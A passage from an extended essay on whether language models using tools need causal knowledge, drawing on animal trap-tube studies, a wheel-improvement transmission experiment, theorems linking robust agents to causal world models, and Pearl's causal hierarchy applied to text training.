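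Only three of nine chimpanzees across two studies performed better than chance on this task. One of them, Megan, was then tested with the trap turned upward, where it could not catch anything. She still pushed from the end farther from the food in 39 of 40 trials. The researchers concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked. A rule like Peacocke's, "To get the food, push from the farther end", would explain both why she succeeded at first and why she kept pushing from that end.

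But an animal that understands traps might also avoid a harmless one, because doing so has no disadvantage. When other researchers gave adult humans tubes with harmless traps, they avoided the traps too. In a related problem on paper, people chose between two rakes for pulling in a reward, one of them next to a hole that could not catch it. The rake on the side without the hole was chosen by 15 of 19 adults in one version and 16 of 19 in another. These adults presumably understood holes, so avoiding a harmless hole is not evidence of failing to understand them.

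A more informative test moves the trap off center, so that pushing from the farther end can drive the food into it. A capuchin monkey that had reliably solved the ordinary tube succeeded in only 20% of these trials. It had apparently learned only to push from the farther end. Two chimpanzees did much better. One made a single mistake, on its first attempt, and the other made three in 30 trials. They may have understood the trap, or they may have started with the same rule and quickly learned another.

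Using the stick may also be part of the difficulty. In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, Seed, Call and colleagues gave eight chimpanzees a version that required no tool. All eight learned to avoid the trap within 40 to 100 trials, and one transferred what it had learned to two tasks that had no visual cue in common. Völter and Call (2014), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Flexible Tool Use in Great Apes*, also note that apes do much better on trap tasks without tools. An animal can therefore fail a tool task despite having causal knowledge, just as it can pass one without it.

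Taylor (2020) recalls that in 2000 there were no studies of causal understanding in birds. In an experiment published in 2009, in which Taylor took part, three of six New Caledonian crows solved a tube with two traps. The same three then solved a problem with a hole in a table, which looks different but works in the same way. Yet they failed a version of the tube with a trap on one side and a hole on the other. Not all of the species' unusual skill with tools comes from working problems out. *Tool-related Cognition in New Caledonian Crows* (Bluff, Weir and colleagues, 2007) reports that tool use appears even in young crows that had no opportunity to learn it from others.

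The evidence has not settled the dispute, partly because the two sides set different standards. Seed and colleagues, in their chapter for *Tool Use and Causal Cognition*, regard an animal as having more than arbitrary associations if it responds to properties that matter for the task, such as weight, and ignores those that do not. Daniel Povinelli and Derek Penn, in the same book, accept that chimpanzees can do this but think it does not require a concept of weight as abstract as the human one. Povinelli and Henley (2020) later tested chimpanzees that were expert at hooking and pulling objects with ropes. The chimpanzees were given a looped rope, which could pull the food in, and a draped rope, which could do so only if the ape held both ends. Povinelli and Henley explain the apes' behavior by relations the apes could perceive, without appealing to an abstract idea of force or connection.

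In *Folk physics in the twenty-first century*, Fragaszy and Mangalam (2020) see skilled tool use as a bodily skill and object to the assumption that it draws on abstract concepts at all. A similar issue arises for a language model that gets new cases right by tracking the properties that matter. It has the knowledge that Seed and colleagues look for, but Povinelli could still deny that it has the concept.

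### Faster wheels without better theories

An experiment with 140 students in Lille, France, appeared to show that people can also improve a technology without understanding it. The students worked with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one meter long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a sliding weight. It runs faster if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its center of mass begins high and slightly forward.

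The experiment ran as follows:

1. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel as fast as possible.
2. The next student in a chain of five saw the last two arrangements and their results, then made five attempts of their own. Payment depended on both the student's own results and the successor's.
3. After the five attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of each pair would be faster.

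In the 14 chains that passed on only the arrangements, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 meters per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. Understanding did not improve. The average score was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth, though students in these chains reportedly did better than guessing.

In another 14 chains, the students could also write a theory for their successor. This made no clear difference to the speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that mentioned both relevant factors, and 18 received one that mentioned neither. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse. They had mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory, so they saw little of the other factor's effect.

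The wheels improved because people kept the faster ones, and the accumulated knowledge was in how the weights were arranged on them rather than in anyone's theory. Recorded tool sessions could work the same way for a language model. If programmers have refined a sequence of commands over the years, a model that copies it benefits from their trial and error without knowing what each command is for.

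Critics doubt that understanding plays so small a part. François Osiurak and colleagues published a partial replication in 2021 in which understanding increased along with speed. The original results also leave room for some implicit knowledge. The students tended to put the center of mass in the middle of the wheel or where it would give a good start, rather than searching at random. The original researchers could not say whether this came from an innate sense of physics, experience with similar objects or schooling. The experiment thus shows that a design can improve more than people's ability to predict how it will perform, but it does not show that people with no causal knowledge would have done as well.

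### Transfer, repair and changed tools

These cases suggest three behavioral marks of causal knowledge. *Transfer* means using what one has learned in a situation that looks different, or acting on what one has only observed. The chimpanzee and the crows that solved new trap problems showed transfer, and so would an ape that shook a branch after seeing the wind do it. Campbell adds that transfer comes in degrees. A tool user may understand the relevance of a property in one task but not in another, or may know that a hammer's weight matters without choosing a heavier one for a bigger nail.

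*Repair* is what a user does when a tool fails. Povinelli and Penn describe an experiment in which researchers secretly weighted a wooden block so that it would not stand up. Chimpanzees kept trying to stand it up, while three-year-old children examined it to find out what was wrong. Trying again can be sensible, as when a second restart has a good chance of working. Looking for the cause shows that the user expects there to be one.

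The third mark is how the learner responds to a *changed tool*, for which the old routine no longer works. The capuchin monkey failed this test when the trap moved, and the thermostat fails it when an air conditioner replaces the heater. How soon the learner adapts matters, because almost any learner will adapt after enough failures. For the same reason, Goldenberg's tests with unfamiliar tools measure whether patients pick the right one before they can try it.

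The marks separate the grades of knowledge in the restart example as follows.

| Test | Egocentric knowledge | General knowledge | Explanatory knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer: the model has never restarted a server, but reads that a power cut rebooted one and brought it back | Does not apply this to its own actions | Tries a restart | Tries a restart if the memory is full |
| Repair: a restart fails | Repeats it or tries another action that has worked before | Also tries actions that have worked for others | Checks the memory and the disk, then chooses |
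| Changed tool: restarts now save the memory's contents and load them again | Continues until its own restarts fail | Continues until its own or others' restarts fail | Stops using restarts for full memories at once |

A long enough list of Peacocke's rules could produce any of these responses. The tests are therefore convincing only if the system is unlikely to already have a rule for the case, which is hard to ensure for a language model trained on many accounts of server faults. Experiments on inventing new uses for objects are meant to avoid this problem. Failures also need a control, as the chimpanzees without sticks showed, because a model may select the right action and still get the syntax of the call wrong.

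A tester can easily change a software tool by rewriting its code and the description that the model reads. If the tester makes `restart_server` restore the memory's contents and updates the description to match, a model with explanatory knowledge should stop using the tool when memory is full. It should still use the tool to apply new settings that take effect only when the server starts. A model that avoids the tool in both cases may simply be reacting to an unfamiliar description.

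## Does competent tool use require a causal model?

In the restart example, a model that relies on the log's 83% figure restarts every server and cures 55% of faults, although it could cure 70% by paging the technician. The difference of 15 percentage points is its *regret*, the amount by which an agent's expected result falls short of the best achievable one. Yet a model doesn't need the 55% figure to avoid this regret, because any estimate below 70% leads it to page the technician. An argument that competence requires causal knowledge therefore has to consider many situations. It can run as follows:

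1. A competent agent has low regret across many changes of circumstance.
2. An agent with low regret across many changes must have learned a causal model.
3. Some language models use tools competently.
4. Those models have therefore learned a causal model.

Step 2 is a mathematical claim, and researchers have proved several versions of it since 2024. Most of the disagreement is about what the proofs' assumptions leave out and whether "competently" means the same in step 3 as in step 1.

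### The good regulator theorem

In a 1970 paper, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that a regulator can only be good at its job if it is a model of whatever it regulates. A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat that keeps a room's temperature steady as the weather changes.

Their proof supports much less than this. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest such regulator always responds the same way to the same state of the system, and they call this fixed rule a model. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) calls this notion of a model "rather silly". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule may even give the same response to every state. By this definition, a program that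 pages the technician after every fault would count as a model of the company's servers.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a broader theorem with a richer notion of a model, based on belief updating. But in their theory an outside observer imposes the model on the system, and the model may be trivial. They use this to explain why some artificial creatures perform tasks with apparently no model. To support the argument about tool use, a theorem has to specify what the agent's model contains.

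### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about an agent that makes a single decision. Some variables may be hidden from the agent, and its success depends on both its decision and the state of the environment. Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent what changed. The agent has to choose well without practising under the new conditions.

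The changes in the theorem are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with one that depends only on the value the variable would otherwise have had. For example, a local intervention may set the variable to a constant, add 2 to it, or swap yes and no. A mixture of local interventions applies each one with a certain probability. Richens and Everitt chose these changes because they can be defined without knowing which variables influence which, so the theorem does not assume the causal graph it is meant to recover.

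Suppose a model has two tools for reading customer records. Tool A reads the main copy of a database and works only if that copy is online (X = 1). Tool B reads a backup, which accepts requests only if the main copy is offline (X = 0). The model cannot see X. A tester can work out how often the main copy is online from the model's choices alone, provided the model always chooses the tool that is more likely to work:

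1. Under normal conditions, the model calls tool A. The main copy must therefore be online more than half the time.
2. The tester announces that they will force the main copy offline with probability p and otherwise leave it alone.
3. The tester raises p until the model switches to tool B. Suppose this happens at p = 0.375.
4. At the switch, both tools must be equally likely to work. Tool A works only if the tester leaves the main copy alone and it is online anyway, so (1 − 0.375) × P(X = 1) = 0.5.
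5. Hence P(X = 1) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

The same method can recover an arrow in the causal graph. Suppose the main copy is offline more often when website traffic is heavy. Heavy traffic may take it offline, or an outage may increase traffic because customers keep reloading the page. The tester also sets the traffic level and looks for the switch again.

| Traffic | Model switches to tool B at | Probability that the main copy is online |
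| --- | --- | --- |
| As usual | p = 0.375 | 0.8 |
| Set to light | p = 0.444 | 0.9 |
| Set to heavy | p = 0.167 | 0.6 |

If outages caused the heavy traffic, setting the traffic would have no effect on the main copy, and an optimal model would switch at 0.375 every time. The switching points differ, so the causal arrow runs from traffic to the main copy. If the two variables have no common cause, the tester can also use the table to work out how often traffic is normally light. This probability, q, satisfies 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.8, which gives q = 2/3. The tester now has the complete causal model of the two variables without having observed either.

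Richens and Everitt proved in general that an agent's optimal choices under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that directly or indirectly influences success. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition that, to control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent has to account for the outcome's direct causes, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

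The theorem fails if a variable affects how widely the results scatter but not their average, because the best choice then stays the same whatever the variable does. Richens and Everitt show that such cases require very specific probabilities. They also assume that no single decision is best under all conditions, which is often false for tools. Using a calculator to multiply two long numbers is better than guessing under any conditions, so a model's reliable use of one isn't evidence of what it knows about the world.

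Richens and Everitt also proved an approximate version of the theorem for agents that, like real ones, choose imperfectly. Suppose the model's success rate may fall short of the best achievable rate by up to 5 percentage points, a shortfall called regret. A switch at p = 0.375 then shows only that the two tools' success rates differ by at most 5 points there, which puts P(X = 1) between 0.76 and 0.84. If the permitted regret is 10 points, the range widens to between 0.72 and 0.88. The error in the general theorem also grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. This error can hide weak causal relations. With a regret of 10 points, for example, the tester could not tell whether heavy traffic lowered the main copy's probability of being online from 0.8 to 0.75 or had no effect.

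Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose with low regret after any of these changes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To judge each patient's risk without experimenting, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

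### What success at long tasks reveals

A tool user often has to reach many goals in the same environment. Richens and colleagues (2025) studied this case. Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the environment, and that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with fixed probabilities. Together, these *transition probabilities* form an action-effect model.

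The agent's goals are sequences of sub-goals, or alternatives between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, defined so that it achieves every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then the agent's choices determine an estimate of each transition probability P with

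error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, the largest possible error is as follows.

| Sub-goals (n) | Failure rate δ = 0.1 | Failure rate δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

An error of 1.00 means that the agent's choices may reveal nothing. In the bottom right case, even an agent that achieves goals of 501 steps only a tenth as often as the best agent reveals a transition probability to within 0.10.

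The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a tool for uploading files works 70% of the time. A tester tells the model to aim for one of two results in the next 20 uploads, either at most k successes or more than k, and to commit to one with its first action. The model can't influence how the uploads turn out, so it should pick the more probable result. That is "more than 13" when k is 13 (61% probability) and "at most 14" when k is 14 (58%). From this switch, the tester can infer that the model's behavior fits a success rate of about 14 in 20.

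In this example and the database example, the tester compares an unknown probability with a number under their own control. An agent that pursues only immediate results never has to make such a comparison. If it wants a file to arrive at once, it should choose an upload tool that works 70% of the time over an email tool that works 60% of the time, and it should make the same choice if the rates are 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at all such immediate goals even though no bound on any transition probability can be inferred from its choices, so such an agent needs no action-effect model.

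An agent that succeeds at long tasks may know little about rare events. If an action has a harmful side effect 1% of the time, the formula allows an error of 0.021 in the agent's estimate of that probability for n = 51 and δ = 0.1, so the agent could treat the side effect as impossible or as three times as likely as it is. A coding agent could complete most long tasks and still misjudge the risk that a cleanup command deletes something important.

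Richens and colleagues also tested their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behavior, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's requirement of a limited failure rate for every goal. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. The strict requirement may therefore matter less in practice, although a 20-state environment is far simpler than a company's computer systems.

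### Why an action-effect model is not a causal graph

The model that the 2025 theorem recovers contains less causal information than the causal graph from the 2024 theorem. Suppose that after a restart, the server usually has free memory and the shop usually answers. An action-effect model gives the probability of each combination. It doesn't show whether the free memory allows the shop to answer or the shop, by answering, clears the waiting requests that had filled the memory, because both causal graphs can produce the same transition probabilities.

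An agent that only has to reach goals with the existing tools does not need to know which graph is right. The difference matters when someone changes the system, for example by adding memory without restarting the server. The new memory will bring the shop back if the shop needs free memory to answer, but not if the dependence runs the other way. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

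An action-effect model can consist entirely of egocentric knowledge, because it only has to cover the agent's own actions. It predicts the results of interventions, since the agent chooses those actions. But it need not include the intermediate steps that make up explanatory knowledge.

### How much competence the theorems assume

In the database example, a model that always calls tool A succeeds 80% of the time under normal conditions, 90% in light traffic and 60% in heavy traffic. Tool B would do worse in all three cases. "Always call A" is therefore the best strategy at every level of traffic, and a model can follow it without knowing anything about traffic or outages. The strategy fails only when someone takes the main copy offline unusually often. The 2024 theorem applies only to agents that can handle such changes to every variable in the environment, in every combination, which is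 far more than people usually mean by competent tool use.

*Causality in the human niche* (2025) adds examples of success without a complete, accurate causal model. Model-free reinforcement learning systems learn which actions lead to rewards without building an explicit model of those actions' effects. Many organisms thrive with little ability to reason about the world through an internal model. People often use causal models that are incomplete and only approximately right.

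Richens and Everitt accept that their requirement is strong. They expect agents with a narrower range of abilities to still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full graph. The database example supports this. If the tester forces the main copy offline 40% of the time, the right choice is tool B. If a model chooses B, the tester can infer that P(X = 1) is at most about 0.83, because otherwise tool A would still be better. Further cases can narrow the range. But how much one can infer depends on which changes the model handles, so one cannot conclude from good tool use that it has a causal model without listing those changes.

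Reaching unfamiliar goals in a fixed environment seems closer to what tool users do, and Richens and colleagues show that a fairly small set of goals is enough for their proof. However, these goals are unusual. For example, users do not normally ask a coding agent to aim for at most 13 successful uploads out of 20. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would also work, but they have not shown that the ordinary work of language models is one of them.

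Tool users can also rely on trial and error. A model that calls tool A, then calls tool B if A returns an error, always gets the customer record, because one of the two tools always works. Under normal conditions this takes 1.2 calls on average. Knowing the state of the main copy would save the second call in one case out of five, but would not improve the success rate.

Retries can remove the practical difference between the 83% and the 55% in the restart example. Suppose a failed restart does no harm, and the technician still fixes 70% of the faults that remain. A model that restarts the server first and pages the technician if that fails will fix 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 86.5% of faults. If it pages the technician first and then restarts the server if needed, it fixes the same share, 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 86.5%. A model that relies on the 83% figure therefore fixes as many faults as one that relies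 on the 55% figure, though it may page the technician later than it should.

Richens and colleagues cite an old idea from robotics. Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act intelligently by constantly looking at its surroundings instead of representing them. The agents in the 2025 theorem may also look at the results of each step, but the either-or goals require them to commit to one option with their first action, before they have seen any results. An agent has to predict results when a choice is final or a failure would do serious harm. For example, a language model that has transferred money to the wrong account or deleted the only copy of a file can't undo the mistake just by trying another tool.

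Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a case of ordinary competence without a coherent model in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always gave valid routes, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from their outputs included nonexistent and physically impossible streets. When the researchers forced detours, some models performed much worse. This agrees with step 2 of the argument, because models without a correct map were not robust to a change of circumstance. But the study counts against step 3, because someone who had tested only ordinary routes would have called the models competent.

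### Containing a model and using it

Richens and Everitt describe a robust agent's choices as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This means that anyone who knows all the choices can work out the causal model, and anyone who has the model can work out good choices. This equivalence does not show that the agent stores the model in a recognisable form or consults it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's behavior, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that the theorem supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

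For example, an engineer could write the database agent as a list of rules:

- Traffic as usual: call tool A if p is below 0.375, otherwise tool B.
- Traffic set to light: call tool A if p is below 0.444, otherwise tool B.
- Traffic set to heavy: call tool A if p is below 0.167, otherwise tool B.

The program contains all the information in the causal model, and a tester could recover the 0.8 and the direction of the arrow from it. But it never calculates a probability, and none of its internal states represents the traffic's influence on the main copy. It is a set of Peacocke's rules. The theorems show causal knowledge only in choices, not in statements or internal states.

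A defender of the argument can reply that such lists quickly become impractical. Each of ten yes/no variables allows four local interventions: leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or swap the two values. Together they give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, not counting mixtures of them with different probabilities. A causal model in which no variable has more than two direct causes needs at most 40 probabilities. A neural network that handled all the combinations would therefore be more likely to compute its choices from something like those 40 numbers than to memorise a million rules. This is a reasonable inference, but neither theorem includes it, and it applies only to agents that handle a huge variety of cases.

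The theorems also do not imply that an agent with poor results lacks knowledge. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent may have an accurate model and plan badly with it. Its regret would be high, and their method might then fail to recover the model. Researchers could still find it by examining the agent's internal activity, as in the Othello experiments.

### Actions that change the environment

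The 2024 theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects its success by changing the environment. The restriction permits reading a customer record, because the call leaves the database unchanged. It excludes restarting a server, because the restart causes the recovery the agent wants, and it excludes most calls that write data for the same reason. Richens and Everitt expected that the restriction mainly simplified their proofs.

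*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents that adapt to changes must have learned the causal model of their environment, even when their actions alter that environment. An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, describes a method for recovering the model and the conditions under which the method works. One of its examples is an AI system that controls a sprinkler and has to keep the grass wet without wasting water when it rains.

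The workshop method works only if the tester already knows the decision's direct effects, including their probabilities. In the restart example, the tester would have to know in advance what a restart does to the server, which is what the argument is about. For tasks that run in steps, the tester has to know only the effects that occur within the same step as the action, and the method can recover those that appear in the next step. This version suits tool use better, since a tool call usually returns its result before the model takes its next step. It still requires the agent to choose optimally under all mixtures of local interventions. In the workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan described an extension to agents with limited regret as work in progress.

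### Hidden causes

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. Under that assumption, the model in the restart example would see the severity of each fault, and the gap between 83% and 55% would not arise. The theorem therefore can't establish that a tool user has learned to distinguish the effect of an action from a correlation caused by a hidden confounder.

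*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do. For these partly random agents, the theorem requires a failure rate below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices reveal nothing about which alternative is more probable.

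Another of his results, which applies to agents that do not choose at random, uses simpler goals. A tester can offer the agent a choice between several successes in a row and a single failure, instead of asking for at most 13 successes in 20 uploads. If the success rate is 70%, three successes in a row (34%) are likelier than a failure on the next upload (30%), but four in a row (24%) are less likely. An optimal agent that switches between three and four therefore shows that the success rate is between about 68% and 72%.

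The extension to hidden states is less useful for the argument than it sounds, for reasons Cifuentes explains. The goals in his proof refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. There is also no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can do as well as possible by acting at random. It only needs to know which of the two alternatives is more probable. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. If the goals referred instead to what the agent can observe, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. He leaves open which probabilities its choices would then reveal.

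Users often give language models goals they can check, such as getting the shop to respond again. A model could pursue such a goal without representing the severity of faults, by tracking how often a restart works and how often a second restart works after the first fails. But it would need the correct figures for its own restarts, which the log does not provide.

### One familiar call, a long chain and a changed tool

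Competent tool use does not require a causal model when the agent makes a single familiar call with an immediate result. The agent only needs a habit of choosing the tool that works best. A model that follows the company's handbook and pages the technician gets the best result available from one call, even if it can't explain why a restart would do worse. But the habit has to come from a good source, because a model that copied the engineers' restarts from the log would fall 15 points short of that result.

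A long chain of tool calls may require an action-effect model if the language model must combine familiar actions to reach many new goals and can't undo its mistakes. Length alone isn't enough, because a model can install a program by copying 40 commands from a manual without being able to predict what any of them does. Suppose a model could reach many new goals by combining familiar actions in sequences of up to 51 steps, without being able to undo its mistakes, and succeeded at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. The theorem implies that its implicit probability estimates for common effects would then be within about 0.1 of the true values. The theorem also assumes that the model can see the state of its environment, which is more plausible for programming, where it can read the files and test results, than for diagnosing faults in a distant data center.

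Adapting to a changed tool comes closest to requiring a causal graph. Suppose a restart used to fix a problem by clearing the memory, and the model reads in the tool's description that a restart no longer does this. The model can work out what to do only if it has learned that clearing the memory was what fixed the problem. Unless it already had a rule for this case, success on the first attempt is evidence that it has learned this part of the graph, but not that it has learned the rest.

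The theorem about changed environments also implies a limit on what training can achieve, because, as Richens and Everitt point out, an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. If the data fit two causal graphs equally well, and the graphs call for different choices after some change in the environment, no amount of training on those data can guarantee that the agent handles the change correctly.

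## Can passive training supply causal knowledge?

Because training data can leave the causal graph open, some researchers conclude that language models cannot know what actions cause. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Language models learn only from observational data.
2. Observational data almost never settle what an intervention would do.
3. So language models cannot learn what actions cause.

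A mathematical theorem supports the claim about observational data, but the claim about language models usually gets much less support. *Better Think Thrice* (2026), a paper on counterfactual questions, assumes that models train "only on observational factual data". Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, describe the training text as passive and static, and treat what models learn from it as correlations. But a learner can passively receive data that records interventions. The argument fails if much of the training text records them.

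### An alert and an error

Suppose a company's log shows, for every hour, whether a monitoring alert was on and whether users saw an error. Each is present in half of the hours, and the two agree 80% of the time. In 40% of hours both are present, in 40% both are absent, in 10% there is only an alert and in 10% only an error. At least three causal stories fit this log:

- The alert causes the error, perhaps by starting a diagnostic program that overloads the server. The error then occurs in 80% of hours with the alert and 20% of hours without it.
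- The error causes the alert. It sets off the alert 80% of the time, and there is a false alarm in 20% of the other hours.
- Heavy traffic, which the log omits, causes both. The alert is on exactly when traffic is heavy, and the error occurs in 80% of those hours and 20% of the others.

| Story | P(error \| alert) | P(error \| do(alert)) | P(alert \| do(error)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert → error | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
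| Error → alert | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Alert ← traffic → error | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model that learns to predict the log will have the same loss whichever causal explanation is true, and any amount of extra log data would not change that. The difference matters to an agent that can switch off the alert. Switching it off cuts errors from 50% of hours to 20% if the alert causes the error, and otherwise has no effect on the error rate.

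The log still gives some information about the intervention. In 40% of hours the alert was on and the error occurred, and in another 10% the alert was on without an error. Forcing the alert on would have changed nothing in those hours. Only the remaining 50% of hours, when the alert was off, are uncertain, so the probability of an error with the alert forced on is between 0.4 and 0.9. Narrowing this range requires either an experiment or an assumption about the causes.

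### What the causal hierarchy theorem proves

The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, generalises this example. It implies that if a causal model is drawn at random from all those with the same visible variables and no loops, then with probability 1 some questions at each higher level of Pearl's hierarchy will remain open even to someone who knows every answer at the level below. More data from the lower level would not help, because that person already knows its probabilities completely.

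Observations alone are never enough to determine the effects of all possible interventions. For any causal model, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the variables are correlated, one way to do this is to have a single hidden variable cause all of them, as traffic causes both the alert and the error.

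The construction also works if the variables are uncorrelated. One of their examples involves four equally common kinds of patient:

- patients who get a treatment and do not recover
- patients who get it and recover, as they would have without it
- patients who do not get it and recover anyway
- patients who do not get it and do not recover, although the treatment would have cured them

If everyone got the treatment, 75% of patients would recover. It looks useless in the records, though, because half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated ones. A treatment with no effect could produce exactly the same records.

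The theorem shows that observations leave some, but not necessarily all, questions about interventions open. It also applies only to someone who makes no causal assumptions. An engineer who knows that the alert merely lights a lamp can rule out the alert as a cause of the error, and then work out from the log that forcing the alert on leaves the error at 50%. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote that the theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference, because many well-known methods combine observations with modest assumptions.

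They also draw the corollary that answering a question at one level requires knowledge at that level or a higher one. Under this corollary, a learner can get that knowledge from someone else's experiment instead of by acting itself.

### Interventions in the training text

Suppose an engineer writes on a forum that she switched the alert on by hand in 20 randomly chosen hours and saw the error in 10 of them. If switching on the alert raises the probability of the error to 80%, she should have seen it in about 16. Her result is 0.5²⁰ / (0.8¹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰) ≈ 87 times as probable if switching on the alert leaves the probability at 50%. A passive reader can do the same calculation, because her post reports interventional data.

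Training text contains many reports of interventions and their results. Scientists publish experiments, companies describe trials of new web pages, and programmers write that a test passed after they changed a line of code. The claim that language models learn only from observational data is therefore false as stated.

Text also supplies causal knowledge without reporting experiments. Authors state what causes what, and they give reasons for their actions, which can reveal a hidden confounder. If the engineers in the restart example had written "minor" or "severe" next to each entry, a reader could use the adjustment formula to get the correct 55%. The reader would have to know that severity influences the restart and the recovery, and not the other way round, but text can supply this too.

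A language model learns only associations between words, because it is trained to predict which words follow which. The theorem, however, concerns observing and intervening on the same variables, and a text can describe interventions as well as anything else. The model can therefore give the right answer to "What happens if I force the alert on?" The theorem does limit what the model can learn about interventions on the text itself, such as inserting a sentence that normally only an expert would write, which is how self-delusion arises.

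Reports of interventions can also mislead. Suppose a fix for a software problem works 20% of the time. Half of the people it works for write about it online, but only 5% of the others do. Out of 1,000 attempts, this produces 100 posts about a success and 40 about a failure, so the fix seems to work 71% of the time. Every attempt was an intervention, but the posts overstate the success rate because people were more likely to report a success. Other reports are confounded, like the restart log.

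The amount of useful evidence in training data also varies by tool. Many people have written about what happens after they delete a file or restart a server. To use a tool that a company built last week, which the training data doesn't cover, a model must rely on the tool's description and on what it knows about similar tools.

### Pearl's change of mind

The learning machines of their day that Pearl and Mackenzie placed on the level of association were programs that fit functions to data. One of Pearl's examples from that period is a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop cannot tell from old sales data, because any earlier doubling may have happened under different market conditions that also affected what customers bought.

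Mackenzie (2023) interviewed Pearl again after the release of GPT-4. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl says he had to reconsider his proof because he had not considered that training text might itself contain causal information. He said the restrictions of the hierarchy "do not hold anymore because the data is text". A program that learned from data on actual firing squads, rather than from texts about causal relationships, could not even understand a question about one.

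Pearl tested ChatGPT with a puzzle about a firing squad. A captain gives a signal, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. ChatGPT first said that shooting people is dangerous, but after several prompts it correctly explained that the second rifleman's shot would have been enough to kill the prisoner. Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He thought it would need prompting from scratch to solve a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure.

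He placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from its own games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but in his view it needs a causal model to infer anything about a move it has never tried or about the combined effect of two interventions.

In a 2024 interview on the Causal Bandits Podcast, *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, the host Alex Molak asked Pearl about the distinction Lampinen and colleagues draw between passive and observational data. Pearl agreed that the hierarchy does not constrain language models, because they can copy the causal models of the people who wrote the text. But he did not count this as learning a model of the world from data, and he called the resulting mixture a "salad of rumors" whose workings nobody understands. In *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, published in Communications of the ACM,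 he makes the same point about authors who already have causal models.

His more recent statements sound stricter. A summary of *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast Making Sense, lists mathematical limits from the ladder of causation among the obstacles to language models. This need not contradict what he said in 2023, since a model that cannot derive causal relations from raw observations could still copy them from text.

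A language model may be able to learn enough causal knowledge for tool use by copying it from text. Most people know that a restart clears a server's memory only because someone told them, and Pearl compared language models to students whose teachers had learned from books. A commenter on the forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* adds that ChatGPT learns decision-making as well as knowledge by imitation, and so might reason causally without having acted during its training.

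### Do language models only recite causal facts?

A language model could answer a causal question correctly just by repeating text it was trained on. Zečević et al. (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, conjecture that when a model succeeds at causal inference, its training text already contained the relevant causal facts in a form it could learn through ordinary correlation. Moritz Willig and colleagues had asked in 2022 whether such models can "talk causality".

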